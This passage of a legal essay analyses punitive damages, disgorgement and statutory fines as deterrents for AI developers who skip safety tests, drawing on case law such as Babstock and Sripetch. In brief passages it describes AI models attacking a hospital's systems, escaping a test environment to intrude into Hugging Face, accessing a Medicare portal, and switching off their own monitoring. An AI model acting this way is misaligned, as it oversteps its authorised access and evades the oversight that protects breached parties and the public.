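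Scholars disagree about whether punitive damages should punish harm to people other than the claimant. Colby thinks that one victim should never receive punitive damages for all the harm a defendant did, and that punishing wrongs against society should be left to the criminal law, which gives defendants more protection. He argues that the existing rules make sense only if punitive damages punish a private wrong, since the claimant must win his own lawsuit, the award must bear some relation to his own loss, and he keeps the money. The California Supreme Court considered this theory in *Johnson* and refused to treat it as a constitutional rule. Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court moved part of the way towards it in *Williams*.

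Hylton filed a friend-of-the-court brief for the buyers in *Johnson*. If the aim of punitive damages is to remove the offender's prospect of gain, as he argues, it should not matter that only one victim has sued.

In *How Should Punitive Damages Work?* (2009), Markel argues that courts are wrong to use one award for several purposes. He would have legislatures create separate awards to punish the defendant, to make it bear the full cost of its conduct, and to compensate the victim for the insult to their dignity. A defendant facing punishment would have more protection than in an ordinary civil case but less than in a criminal one. Markel disagrees with Colby's view that a defendant must get either all the criminal safeguards or none.

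A legislature could use Markel's approach to create a gain-based award against AI developers that did not count as punishment. Markel's deterrence award fits Weil's proposal better, because it aims for optimal rather than complete deterrence. But Markel says the deterrence award could go only as far as *Williams* allows, so calling an award something other than punitive damages might not free it from those limits.

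Even Colby's theory may leave some room for a gain-based award against an AI developer. If the tests the developer skipped would have prevented the claimant's injury, its $100 million gain came from wronging that claimant. Colby could reply that the developer wronged everyone it put at risk and that one claimant should not collect for all of them. The harder dispute is over the $900 million that comes from dividing by q.

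### The English rule

English courts can award punitive damages, which they call exemplary damages, when a defendant calculated that its conduct would earn it more than the compensation it would have to pay. Lord Devlin set out this rule in *Rookes v Barnard* (1964). He limited exemplary damages to such cases, oppressive conduct by government officials, and cases where a statute authorised them.

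In *Cassell v Broome* (1972), a publisher published a book despite warnings that it was libellous. The House of Lords explained that punitive damages did not require the defendant to have weighed its gains and losses precisely. It was enough that the defendant knew its conduct was unlawful, or did not care whether it was, and went ahead because the likely advantage outweighed the likely penalty.

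This rule is close to the gain-based formula's condition for a positive award, which is that the gain must exceed the expected compensation. The developer in the running example stood to gain $100 million and expected to pay $5 million in compensation, so a court could award exemplary damages if the developer knew it was doing wrong. A developer that saved only $2 million would fall outside the rule, because it would expect to pay more than that in compensation.

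The English test does not set the amount. A court may add exemplary damages only if compensation is not enough to punish the defendant, and Lord Devlin urged restraint. In *Cassell*, the publisher paid £25,000 in exemplary damages on top of £15,000 in compensation. English courts have no fixed multiple like the American one, but they seem unlikely to divide a developer's gain by q and award $950 million.

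The claimant also has to prove the developer's state of mind. Forgetting to run a test would not be enough, because the developer would not have calculated anything. Lower courts used to refuse exemplary damages for negligence because no court had awarded them for that tort before 1964. The House of Lords abandoned that restriction in *Kuddus v Chief Constable of Leicestershire* (2001), so deliberately skipping tests might now be enough.

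### The $950 million award

In an American court, the claimants in the running example would first have to prove malice or whatever state of mind their state requires. The judge would then have to decide whether to allow an award of 19 times their compensation. The table shows the award under each multiple the Supreme Court has mentioned. The last column gives the lowest q at which that award would still make the developer break even.

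| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive award | Total payment | Expected payment at a q of 10% | Lowest q for breaking even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $950 million | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| Nine times compensation | $450 million | $500 million | $50 million | 20% |
| Four times compensation | $200 million | $250 million | $25 million | 40% |
| Equal to compensation | $50 million | $100 million | $10 million | 100% |

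The bottom row happens to give the same total as Alabama's factor, which is the gain with no adjustment for q. That row may also show the most realistic limit, because $50 million is a substantial sum. In 2008 the Supreme Court limited punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to the amount of compensation, although it was applying federal maritime law, not the Constitution.

The claimants could ask the judge to compare the punitive award with their potential harm as well as their actual loss, as *Gore* allows, but only their own share of the catastrophe would count. If the $10 trillion of damage were spread evenly over about 340 million Americans, each would lose roughly $29,000. A hundred claimants would add $2.9 million to their $50 million, and the punitive award would still be about 18 times the total.

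Under *Johnson*, the claimants could still use evidence of the gain to show that the developer's conduct was reprehensible and to argue for punitive damages of nine times compensation instead of an equal amount. Even if they won the higher amount, skipping the tests would still have been profitable.

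## Near misses in which nobody can prove a loss

The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages are based on the claimant's compensation, and after many near misses there is none. Suppose the developer in the running example skips its tests, and the released model tries to break into a hospital's computers but fails. The hospital has lost nothing, but the developer is still $100 million better off, so an award measured by its gain looks ideal.

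After a near miss, it is hard to find somebody who can claim the developer's gain. Courts sometimes make a defendant hand over a gain to a claimant who lost nothing, but only if the defendant violated one of the claimant's rights. Carelessness that injures nobody usually doesn't violate anyone's rights.

### The gambling machines in *Babstock*

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc. v. Babstock* (2020) is the leading decision on whether people can claim the profits of negligence without proving harm. Atlantic Lottery approves licences for video lottery terminals in Newfoundland and Labrador. These are electronic gambling machines found mostly in bars. Douglas Babstock wanted to sue on behalf of everyone in the province who had paid to play them. He said the machines tricked people and the company should have warned players of risks including addiction and suicidal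 thoughts.

He wanted the company to pay the players six years of its profits from the machines instead of compensation, even if none of them could show a loss. MLT Aikins' *A Long Waive Goodbye*, a law firm's note on the case, says the players put those profits at $60 million to $90 million a year, which comes to $360 million to $540 million over the six years. Claiming profits would have spared them from proving what each of thousands of players had lost and why. According to Torkin Manes' *Disgorgement of Profit*, they did not even allege that warnings would have changed how much they spent.

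The claim relied on an old doctrine called "waiver of tort". Under it, if someone wrongfully sold another person's goods, the owner could claim the proceeds of the sale instead of the value of the goods. From 2004, some Canadian judges thought the doctrine might also let people sue for a wrongdoer's profits without first proving an ordinary tort. The lower courts therefore let the players' case go ahead.

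All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada rejected that theory, and a majority of five ended the case. Negligence is a wrong only if it causes damage, or, as Fasken's *The Supreme Court Tightens The Rules For Disgorgement Or Gain-Based Remedies* (2020) puts it, negligence "in the air" is not actionable. A driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may be fined, but the pedestrians he missed cannot sue him for negligence. Since the players had not alleged any damage, there was no wrong for disgorgement to remedy. Justice Russell Brown, in a passage quoted by the law firm Lawson Lundell, objected to letting the remedy determine liability.

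Blakes' *SCC Waves Goodbye to Waiver of Tort* reports that the majority also called disgorgement for harmless negligence a remedy arising out of "legal nothingness" and a development too radical for courts, which change the common law gradually.

Some other wrongs do not require damage. Davies' *Gambling on a Novel Cause of Action* mentions breach of confidence and breach of fiduciary duty (a duty of loyalty, such as a trustee owes). So a company whose confidential documents an AI developer secretly used for training might claim the resulting profits without showing a loss. The hospital in the example could not, because its complaint is that the developer was careless. The Supreme Court of Canada did not decide whether someone injured by negligence can claim the profits instead of compensation, and WeirFoulds' *Waiver of Tort Is Dead, Long Live Disgorgement (Maybe)* (2020) treats that question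 as unsettled.

The judges split over the players' other main argument, that the company had broken a contract to provide safe games. Breaking a contract is a wrong even if it causes no loss, but the majority allowed disgorgement for it only where ordinary remedies would not work, for example because nobody could calculate the loss or express it in money. They did not think the players' losses were of that kind. The four dissenting judges would have let the contract claim continue. Lerners' *The Remedy Tail Can’t Wag the Liability Dog* (2020) discusses their view that disgorgement, nominal damages and punitive damages might all have been available.

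An AI developer's business customers might do better than the gamblers. Suppose a developer agrees by contract to run a particular safety test and skips it, but the model works properly. The customer got a riskier product than it paid for, and the difference in value would be hard to measure. This could fit the majority's exception, although no court seems to have tested the argument. The exception would not help the hospital, which had no contract with the developer.

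### What American law requires

American law is more willing to take a wrongdoer's profits. Under the Restatement (Third) of Restitution, a conscious wrongdoer has to give up the net profit from the wrong. That means someone who knows that the conduct wrongs the claimant, or who goes ahead despite a known risk that it does. This definition seems to cover managers who released a model after their own staff warned them that it needed more tests, but it would not cover an engineer who forgot to run a test.

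But the Restatement requires an actionable interference with the claimant's own legally protected interests. The managers could therefore know that they were endangering the public and still owe nothing to the hospital that their model failed to break into.

The US Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) collects several cases in which claimants received the profits without having lost anything. In Kentucky, a man ran a cave as a tourist attraction although about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not enter the cave from his own land, but the court gave him a third of the profits. In Washington state, a company used someone's egg-washing machine while the owner had no use for it, and had to pay the owner what it made by doing so. A coal company in Virginia had permission to carry coal from one tract of land by rail across the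 claimant's property, but also carried coal from other tracts. In each case the defendant made money by using the claimant's property.

In *Punishment and Disgorgement as Contract Remedies* (2003), Ernest Weinrib, a legal theorist at the University of Toronto, offers an explanation for why property matters so much. He argues that a private lawsuit should only undo an injustice between the two people in it. The idea that nobody should profit from a wrong explains why the defendant should lose the money, but not why the claimant should get it. An owner can claim it because whoever owns a thing is also entitled to what it earns.

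In an Israeli case, a seller promised to deliver steel to one buyer but sold it to another, and the court awarded the profit from that sale to the first buyer. Weinrib criticises the decision because the steel belonged to the seller until it was delivered. The buyer had a right to delivery, and compensation would cover the breach of that right. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips its tests makes its money from its own model, and a hospital that was nearly hacked has no better claim to that money than anyone else.

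Weinrib acknowledges that his argument will not persuade people who reject its starting point. Anybody who wants damages to deter will reject that starting point, because if the aim is to make skipping tests unprofitable, it does not much matter who receives the money. But *Babstock* suggests that judges are closer to Weinrib than to the economists, at least when the claimant has suffered nothing.

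A legislature could create a right to sue over near misses, but claimants might be unable to use it in federal court, where the Constitution requires them to show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Congress had given consumers a right to sue, but the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to other businesses could recover damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332, whose files also contained false alerts, could not.

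The Court compared them with a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she has no reason to sue. The hospital is in much the same position. State courts do not have to follow this rule, so a state could let its own courts hear such claims.

### Punishing misconduct that hurt nobody

Markel (2009), in *Retributive Damages*, takes nearly the opposite view from Weinrib. He thinks punishment should depend on what the wrongdoer chose to do, and that luck should not excuse anyone. He quotes two other scholars' example of a man who throws a child out of a skyscraper window, only for the child's suspenders to catch on a flagpole. The child is barely hurt, but the man deserves severe punishment.

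Weinrib thinks that deliberate wrongdoing is an affront to the whole system of rights as well as to the victim, but that the state should answer it through the criminal law. He suggests this is why there are attempted crimes but no attempted torts. Markel replies that prosecutors have too little time and money to pursue all such cases, and proposes a civil fine that private people could help the state collect.

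Under Markel's proposal, a victim of misconduct could seek the fine in an ordinary lawsuit. When the misconduct hurt nobody, anyone who discovered it could take the evidence to the state's lawyers. If the state sued and won, the informant would receive part of the money. If it declined to sue, it would have to publish its reasons, and the informant could then bring the case. Markel would require at least recklessness and clear and convincing evidence, and he would let states make the informant's lawyers risk paying the defendant's costs if they lost.

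The fine would depend mainly on how reprehensible the conduct was, and the court would add whatever the defendant had gained beyond any compensation it owed. If it owed no compensation after a near miss, the court would add the whole gain. In the running example, an employee who knew that the developer had deliberately skipped its tests could start a case worth at least $100 million to the state without waiting for the model to hurt someone. An outside researcher who only saw the model behave dangerously would have a weaker case, because she could not tell whether the developer had skipped any tests.

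Markel mentions that California used to let uninjured people sue over unfair business practices, that law firms abused the system, and that voters in 2004 limited these suits to people the practices had injured. He suggests that states could restrict his version to misconduct that risked physical harm or large financial losses. That restriction would still cover most of the AI cases that matter here.

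### Public enforcers after *Sripetch*

A government agency can seek disgorgement without having lost anything itself. The best-developed American example is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market and has asked courts to order disgorgement since the 1970s. For years it often sent the money to the Treasury instead of to investors, and often took more than the defendant had made.

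In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the US Supreme Court let the SEC continue to seek disgorgement, but only of the net profit from a violation and only for the benefit of victims. The ruling left lower courts disagreeing about whether someone who had lost no money could be a victim.

Ongkaruck Sripetch ran frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some of them, he and his partners bought cheap shares, promoted the company until the price rose, and sold. He accepted that a court could order disgorgement, but when the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, he said it had no evidence that investors had suffered financial losses. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that the SEC does not have to prove a loss. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that when a wrongdoer has gained and nobody is poorer, courts have traditionally taken away the gain rather than let him keep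 it.

Sripetch v. SEC is the clearest support in American law for taking a gain when there is no loss to match it, but it doesn't go as far as an AI near miss would need. Business groups had worried that the SEC might seek disgorgement for violations that invaded no investor's rights. The Court did not address that concern, because Sripetch had not disputed that he violated his investors' rights. A hospital that a model tried but failed to hack might have suffered no violation of its rights.

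The limit to net profits is a bigger obstacle to deterrence. An agency with the SEC's powers could take $100 million from the developer in the running example. It could not divide that gain by q, the probability of liability, because the extra $900 million would be a penalty. To deter developers from skipping tests, it would therefore have to catch nearly every one that did. Congress could also authorise penalties, but the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a defendant has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks them. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a separate opinion in *Sripetch* that the SEC's disgorgement claims now require a jury too.

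No American agency has comparable power over how developers test their models. The SEC could act if a developer lied to investors about its safety testing, but it would take what the lie had brought in, not what the developer saved on the tests. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is in a weaker position because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the provision the agency had relied on for decades to recover wrongdoers' gains did not allow it to do so.

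### Two incidents in 2026

Hugging Face itself stopped the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models, and presumably had to pay for an investigation and repairs. The intrusion was therefore a near miss with a provable but modest loss, and Hugging Face would be the obvious claimant.

Hugging Face might not be able to sue for negligence, because American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue over a break-in that cost it at least $5,000, including the cost of responding, but it requires intentional access, and OpenAI could argue that nobody there intended its models to attack anyone. For most such break-ins, the act also limits the victim to its economic losses, so there would be no punitive damages to base on OpenAI's gain. People who kept files on Hugging Face would have an even harder time, because under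 *TransUnion* they probably couldn't sue in federal court unless the models took or misused their data.

The gain is also hard to connect with the intrusion. The models used Hugging Face's computers without permission, much as the company in Washington used the egg-washing machine. But OpenAI has nothing to hand back unless the intrusion produced something useful to it. The lapse saved it the money and time needed to build a stronger test environment. A court following the Restatement might attribute this saving to OpenAI's carelessness with its own equipment rather than to the use of Hugging Face's.

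Suppose a court did accept the saving as the measure, that a secure environment would have cost $4 million, and that Hugging Face lost $1 million. These figures are invented. At a q of 10 percent, the total would be $40 million, of which $39 million would be punitive. That is 39 times the loss, far above the multiples courts usually allow. OpenAI's later pause in training should reduce the total, since the pause used up some of the time it had saved.

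California's lawsuit avoids some of these problems. The state does not have to show that it lost money, and its claim covers OpenAI's allegedly risky practices in general, not only one badly built test environment. But the state still has to show which profits came from those practices. The models escaped during a test, when they were not earning anything, so there may be no such profits unless safer testing would have delayed a release.

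The other incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government agency that runs the scheme could probably show some cost, if only for investigating. Patients whose records nobody had seen would have no claim. Even a patient whose records had been read might have lost no money, and negligence in Australia, as in Canada, requires damage.

Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy without proving damage, and the court can order the defendant to account for its profits. This is almost the remedy that the players in *Babstock* wanted, because Parliament made the invasion itself a wrong. It applies only if the invasion was intentional or reckless, so a patient would have to show at least that the developer knew its system might invade privacy and unjustifiably took the risk. Even then, the profit would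 have to come from the invasion, and there might be none if the system looked at the patient's records and did nothing with them.

### A hazard found before release

Nobody can sue over a hazard that a developer finds before releasing the model. Suppose a developer skips half of its planned tests, and a week before the launch an engineer happens to notice that the model switches off its own monitoring. The company cancels the launch. It was reckless and then lucky, but it wronged no customer or member of the public, and its only gain was the money it saved by skipping the tests.

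It would probably be a mistake to let a public enforcer take even that. A developer that finds a hazard and holds the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is doing what the law should encourage. If finding a hazard could leave developers owing money, they would have an incentive to look less carefully. Markel's scheme would reach some of these cases because he would punish recklessness regardless of the outcome. He would give defendants credit for measures they took after discovering the misconduct, which would weaken that incentive but not remove it.

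The case for public enforcement is much stronger if the developer releases the model and somebody finds the hazard before it hurts anyone. The developer has already made its $100 million, and no private claimant can take it without an injury. If a public enforcer could act, and the developer's overall chance of having to pay rose from 10 percent to 40 percent, the total needed to remove the gain would fall from $1 billion to $250 million. The developer could more easily pay that, and it would have less risk to insure against.

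### Who should receive the money

Giving the whole award to the claimant is hardest to defend after a near miss. If a hospital received $1 billion after a model tried and failed to hack it, Weinrib would call most of the money a windfall or, in effect, a reward for acting as a private prosecutor.

Returning the gain to victims, as *Liu* requires, also works poorly when the main victims are everyone the catastrophe might have killed. Sharing $1 billion among 340 million Americans would give each about $3, which most would not notice. *Liu* did not decide whether the SEC may seek disgorgement when it cannot feasibly distribute the money. *Sripetch* also left that question open, along with the SEC's claim that a 2021 change in the law lets the government keep the money. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) identifies insider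 trading as an area where the answer will matter, because its victims are often hard to identify.

Markel would give the state most of the money and pay the person who brought the case a modest fixed sum plus legal fees. Several states already divide punitive damages with a public fund. Indiana takes 75 percent for a fund that compensates victims of violent crime. Georgia also takes 75 percent, after costs, but only in product liability cases. In those cases it allows only one punitive award for any act or omission, a limit that would prevent successive victims from claiming the same gain, at least within Georgia.

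Iowa's rule suits an AI near miss best. If the defendant aimed its conduct at the claimant, the claimant keeps the whole award. Otherwise the claimant gets at most a quarter, after costs and fees, and the rest goes to a public trust fund. A developer that skips tests endangers people it doesn't know, so most of what remains after costs and fees would go to the fund. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor whose work Markel discusses, defends this kind of division as a way to compensate society for harm the defendant caused to people outside the lawsuit. If no court could collect damages after a harm occurred, a payment into a public fund may be the only compensation the public gets.

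Dividing the award can weaken deterrence, however, because these laws usually apply to a court's award and not to an earlier settlement. Suppose the claimants in the running example expect to win $50 million in compensation and $950 million in punitive damages. If the state would take 75 percent of the punitive damages, the claimants would keep $287.5 million. Both sides would do much better by settling for $600 million, which would save the developer $400 million. But with a 10 percent chance of paying $600 million, the developer expects to pay only $60 million and gains $100 million by skipping the tests, so skipping them is profitable again.

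With a harm-based award, the developer could still expect to pay more than it gained after the same discount. If the claimants settled the $10.05 billion claim for $6 billion, the developer would still expect to pay $600 million, six times its gain. To protect a gain-based award, a state would have to take its share of settlements too, or require a judge to approve them.

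## Awards and fines that combine gain with harm

A gain-based award only offsets the developer's expected gain, so skipping tests becomes profitable again if the developer can settle at a discount. A harm-based award is large enough to leave room for a discount, but someone has to estimate N, the expected uncollectable harm. In the running example, where a developer gained $100 million by skipping tests and has a 10 percent chance of paying, the gain-based total is $1 billion and the harm-based total is $10.05 billion. Several designs start from the gain, which a court may be able to measure, and add some of the protection of a harm-based award.

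### Adding a margin to the gain

The simplest fix is to charge the defendant's gain plus a margin, as Polinsky and Shavell suggest for negligence cases. They presume that the total would still be less than the harm.

To choose the margin, a court has to know how far off its estimate of the gain might be. Suppose it misses the $18 million of later profit that the developer in the running example earned by launching first, and measures the gain at $82 million instead of $100 million. If it adds $20 million and divides by 10 percent, the total is $1.02 billion. The developer then expects to pay $102 million, so it runs the tests. But if the court counts only the $12 million that testing would have cost, the same margin gives a total of $320 million, and the developer gains $68 million on average by skipping the tests.

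In Polinsky and Shavell's model the act always causes harm, so their margin only has to cover mistakes about the gain. An AI developer's margin also has to cover mistakes about q, the probability of liability. If the developer thinks its chance of paying is 5 percent and the court used 10 percent, the total has to be at least $2 billion. A court that measured the gain at $82 million would need to add $118 million before dividing by q, which is more than the gain.

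A fixed sum works better than a percentage when the gain is small. In the example of the $2 million test, the gain-based award was less than compensation, and the developer would skip the test if it put its chance of paying below 4 percent. With a fixed $20 million margin, the total is $220 million, and the threshold falls to 0.9 percent. For the $100 million gain, the same margin lowers the threshold only from 10 percent to 8.3 percent.

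A court cannot work out from the gain whether the sum should be $20 million or $200 million. Existing law has no settled figure either. Alabama's judges consider whether the defendant should "also sustain a loss", without saying how much. Polinsky and Shavell cite a federal environmental statute that requires penalties of at least the value of the delay to the polluter, and a racketeering statute that allows fines of up to twice the gross profits.

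### Huang's substitution

Huang proposes in *The Equipoise Effect* that courts use disgorgement where harm is hard to measure and harm-based awards elsewhere. This combination works because disgorgement only makes a wrongdoer break even.

Let g be the developer's gain, r what it pays under the harm-based award, and p the chance that the court uses that award. With probability p the developer ends up with g − r. Otherwise the court takes the gain and the developer ends up with nothing. Going ahead is therefore worthwhile only if:

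p(g − r) > 0

If p is above zero, this is true exactly when g is larger than r, which is also the test the developer would apply if every award were harm-based. The value of p changes the size of the developer's expected gain or loss, but not which of the two it expects, so a developer that is wrong about p can still make the same choice. Huang points out that someone who expects a harm-based award one time in five makes the same choice as someone who expects it two times in three.

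In the running example, g is $100 million and r, the expected harm-based payment, is $1.005 billion. If every award were harm-based, the developer would expect to lose $905 million by skipping its tests. If one in five were harm-based and the rest were gain-based, with both kinds adjusted for q, it would still expect to lose $181 million, so it would run the tests in either case.

Mixing gain-based and harm-based awards also repairs the main defect of gain-based awards, because a mistake about the gain matters less when courts do not always rely on it. Suppose courts always miss the $18 million of later profit when they calculate the gain. The developer would still run its tests if more than about 2 percent of awards were harm-based. If courts counted only the $12 million cost of the tests, the threshold would be about 9 percent. So a small share of harm-based awards could provide most of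 the margin that gain-based awards lack.

Three conditions have to hold for the mixture to leave the developer's choice exactly as it was:

- The developer must think there is some chance of a harm-based award in its own case.
- The harm-based awards that courts do make must have the same average as they would if courts made them in every case.
- Disgorgement must take exactly the gain, so that no other cost or benefit is left to influence the decision.

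The condition that p is above zero may be the hardest to meet for frontier AI. N is always difficult to measure, so a court that followed the proposal literally would always choose disgorgement. Developers would learn to expect this, p would be zero, and the award would be an ordinary gain-based one with no margin. The proposal could work if some courts accepted experts' estimates of N, others rejected them as too speculative, and developers could not predict which court they would face. No court seems to have made an AI developer pay for a catastrophe that its model risked but did not cause, so a developer could reasonably put p close to zero.

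Awards based on guesswork can still meet the second condition if their errors cancel out, leaving the right average. Selecting between harm and gain case by case is a bigger problem. Huang imagines a chemical company with a leaking train car that expects courts to award compensation when a spill is bad and to take its savings when the spill is minor. The company then faces stronger deterrence than the average spill justifies.

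With AI, the bias would probably run the other way. A data leak leaves records and customers who can prove their losses, while estimates of the risk of an engineered pandemic rest on expert opinion. Suppose, under strict liability, that a release would earn a developer $500 million and that its expected harm is equally likely to be $200 million or $5 billion, but the developer cannot tell which in advance. If courts charge for harm in the $200 million case, but take only the gain in the $5 billion case because nobody can prove the larger figure, the developer makes $300 million half the time and breaks even the other half. It therefore releases the model, although the average expected harm is $2.6 billion.

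On the third condition, Huang shows that costs outside the award deter developers more when courts mix harm-based and gain-based awards. If being sued costs the developer x in legal fees under either award, it goes ahead only if g − r is greater than x/p. Suppose a model's benefit to its developer exceeds its expected harm by $40 million and the legal fees are $20 million. The developer releases the model if every award is harm-based. If only one award in three is harm-based, the excess would have to be more than $60 million, so the developer keeps a useful model off the market. Huang's solution is to subtract the legal fees from the award whenever a court takes the gain.

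He also suggests using disgorgement after near misses. In his example, an oil company skips customary safety checks and starts a spill, but unusual seismic conditions seal the well before much oil escapes. A public enforcer could take what the company saved on the checks and leave harm-based penalties for more typical spills. This makes sense for oil because there will be other spills. But after an AI catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or closes the courts, there would be no later case in which to impose the harm-based penalty, and p would again depend on courts being willing to estimate N.

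### Taking a share of each

A court could avoid relying on the developer's uncertainty by charging a fixed share of both the gain and the harm in every case. Huang gives the example of a company that fails to inspect its spinach, making a hundred people seriously ill. If the regulator can measure the harm to only ten of them, it can charge for that harm and add 90 percent of what the company saved. Courts have already approved such fractions, as when a federal judge accepted an antitrust settlement in which Morgan Stanley gave up 22 percent of its gain.

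If a court in the running example charged a tenth of the harm-based total plus nine-tenths of the gain-based total, the award would be about $1.9 billion, and the developer would expect to pay about $190 million, nearly twice its gain. If the jury overestimated N by a factor of ten, the award would rise by $9 billion, compared with $90 billion under a fully harm-based award. If it underestimated N so badly that the harm-based total was only just above the gain-based total, the award would still be slightly more than $1 billion. The jury would still have to estimate N in every case, which Huang's substitution was supposed to avoid, but its errors would change the award by only a tenth as much as they would under a fully harm-based award.

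Another of his formulas works less well here. Where a company has a one in three chance of being caught, he would add a penalty of twice the gain to ordinary compensation. With a 10 percent chance, the equivalent penalty is nine times the gain. In the running example, a developer that is caught would owe $900 million plus $50 million in compensation, so it expects to pay $95 million and comes out $5 million ahead. Like a charge equal to the compensated harm, the formula leaves the developer with an expected profit whenever its gain exceeds that harm, as it does here.

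### The greater of gain and harm

Copyright owners can choose to recover either their own losses or the infringer's profits. Huang explains that this choice deters infringers, even though disgorgement alone would not, because an infringer who doesn't know which figure will be larger could break even or lose money but can't profit.

This rule would usually produce the harm-based award against a developer that skipped its tests. A court that finds a breach by comparing costs with risks has already decided that the harm is greater than the gain, so the claimants would choose harm and the jury would have to estimate N. The gain would serve only as a minimum, which matters when the claimants prove breach in another way, for example by showing that the developer departed from its own published safety framework. If the jury then put N at only $20 million, the harm-based total would be $250 million,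 and the claimants would take the $1 billion based on gain.

Under strict liability, letting claimants choose between harm-based and gain-based damages would keep useful models off the market, because claimants would take the gain whenever it was larger than the harm. Gain-based damages alone would also keep useful models off the market. Huang proposes letting claimants choose only after a further finding, such as negligence or bad intent.

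The best-known rule of this type in American law is the federal criminal fine used in the Boeing case. The statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571(d), allows a fine of up to twice the "gross" gain or loss, unless calculating it would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing (quoted in a Justice Department (2024) manual for tax prosecutors). A dispute about how much revenue an early release brought in could easily do that, and the ordinary maximum would then apply, which is only $500,000 for a company convicted of a felony.

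Twice the gain in the running example is $200 million, and twice the victims' loss is $100 million. A $200 million fine and the $50 million in compensation total $250 million, so a developer with a 10 percent chance of having to pay expects to pay $25 million. Doubling the gain is the right adjustment only for a wrongdoer with a 50 percent chance of paying. The word "gross" might raise the maximum fine to $300 million, because the gain would be $150 million if the court did not subtract the cost of serving the extra customers.

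The loss part of the rule does not provide the missing margin, because it covers only loss that the offence caused, not loss that it risked. If Congress counted expected harm as well, the maximum would be twice N, or $2 billion, and a 10 percent chance of paying that amount would deter the developer without any adjustment for q.

Prosecutors also need a crime to charge, and skipping safety tests is not usually one. Boeing was charged with fraud. An older edition of the Justice Department's manual warned prosecutors to take account of *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), which requires a jury to find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum sentence. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 that this applies to fines, so prosecutors cannot count uncertainty about the gain against the wrongdoer, as a civil claimant can.

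Judges have sometimes been allowed to calculate less precisely than this. A former U.S. Sentencing Commission guideline set one limit on fines at three times the gain, and according to its commentary, the Commission did not intend precise or detailed calculation.

### Multiplying the gain by a risk grade

A court could instead multiply the gain-based total by a number that depends on how dangerous the omission was. Nobody seems to have proposed this for AI developers, so the grades and multipliers here are hypothetical. Suppose a legislature set a multiplier of 1.5 for omissions that risk ordinary injuries or financial losses, 3 for those that risk dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and 5 for those that risk a catastrophe no developer could pay for. The court would have to assign the omission to one of these grades, but it would not have to estimate N.

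The running example belongs in the top grade, so the total is $5 billion, and the developer runs the tests unless it thinks its chance of paying is below 2 percent. The grades also lead to different awards for some omissions that save the same amount. If a data-leak test and a virus test each cost $20 million, the plain gain-based award for skipping either is $200 million. With the grades, the award is $300 million for skipping the data-leak test and $1 billion for skipping the virus test, so a company with enough staff for only one has a reason to choose the virus test.

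Two experts whose estimates of N differ by a factor of a hundred could easily agree on that ranking. They would find it harder to agree on a grade for an omission that could lead to a catastrophe only through a long chain of unlikely events. If the grade depends only on the worst possible outcome, a good lawyer could argue that almost any omission deserves the top grade. If it also depends on probability, the experts would again have to argue about probability, at least near the boundaries between grades, where moving up a grade adds $2 billion to the award in the running example.

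Hanson's checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone might help a court assign the grade. Weil's objection that the checklist weights every item equally matters less if the court uses it only to sort cases into three groups. A court could also use the danger thresholds in the developer's framework, but developers would then have a reason to set them high.

Multiplying the gain-based total does little when the gain is small. Five times the total for a $2 million test is $100 million, and a wrong setting that saved nothing would still bring no punitive damages. Adding a graded sum would work better, much as the EPA adds a gravity component to the economic benefit. If the top grade added $50 million before the division by q, the total for the $2 million test would be $520 million. But almost all of that award would come from the grade, so the legislature would in effect be guessing N itself.

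A multiplier also makes the constitutional problem worse by raising the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In the running example, the punitive part of a $5 billion award is 99 times the compensation, compared with 19 times under the plain gain-based measure. A legislature could avoid the comparison with compensation by making the graded amount a civil penalty payable to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

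### Fines based on computing cost

Legislators have mostly preferred figures that nobody has to estimate after an incident. California's SB 1047 would have based its fines on the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws, would have let the Attorney General seek up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. The bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have exceeded $10 million.

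To calculate the limit on the fine, a court would have needed to know how much computing the developer used and the average market price of cloud computing at the time. The court could have imposed the fine even if no loss had occurred, because it also covered violations that posed an imminent risk to public safety. Those could have included a model's failed attempt to break into a hospital.

Suppose the model in the running example cost $1 billion to train. The maximum fine for a first violation would be $100 million, equal to the gain. But the developer has only a 10 percent chance of paying, so it expects to pay $10 million. For the expected fine alone to equal the gain, training would have to cost $10 billion, or about $3.3 billion for a repeat offender.

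The same fine would be a much stronger deterrent when the savings are small. A 10 percent chance of a $100 million fine is an expected fine of $10 million, five times what the developer saved by skipping the $2 million test. Unlike a gain-based award, the fine stays the same whether the company saved a few days' work or launched a month ahead of a rival. Training cost is also only a loose guide to danger. A company that found a cheaper way to train an equally capable model would face a lower maximum fine.

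The bill would have allowed the Attorney General to seek punitive damages on top of the fine, but only under California's ordinary rule on malice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) came out exactly a year later.

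### Fixed caps

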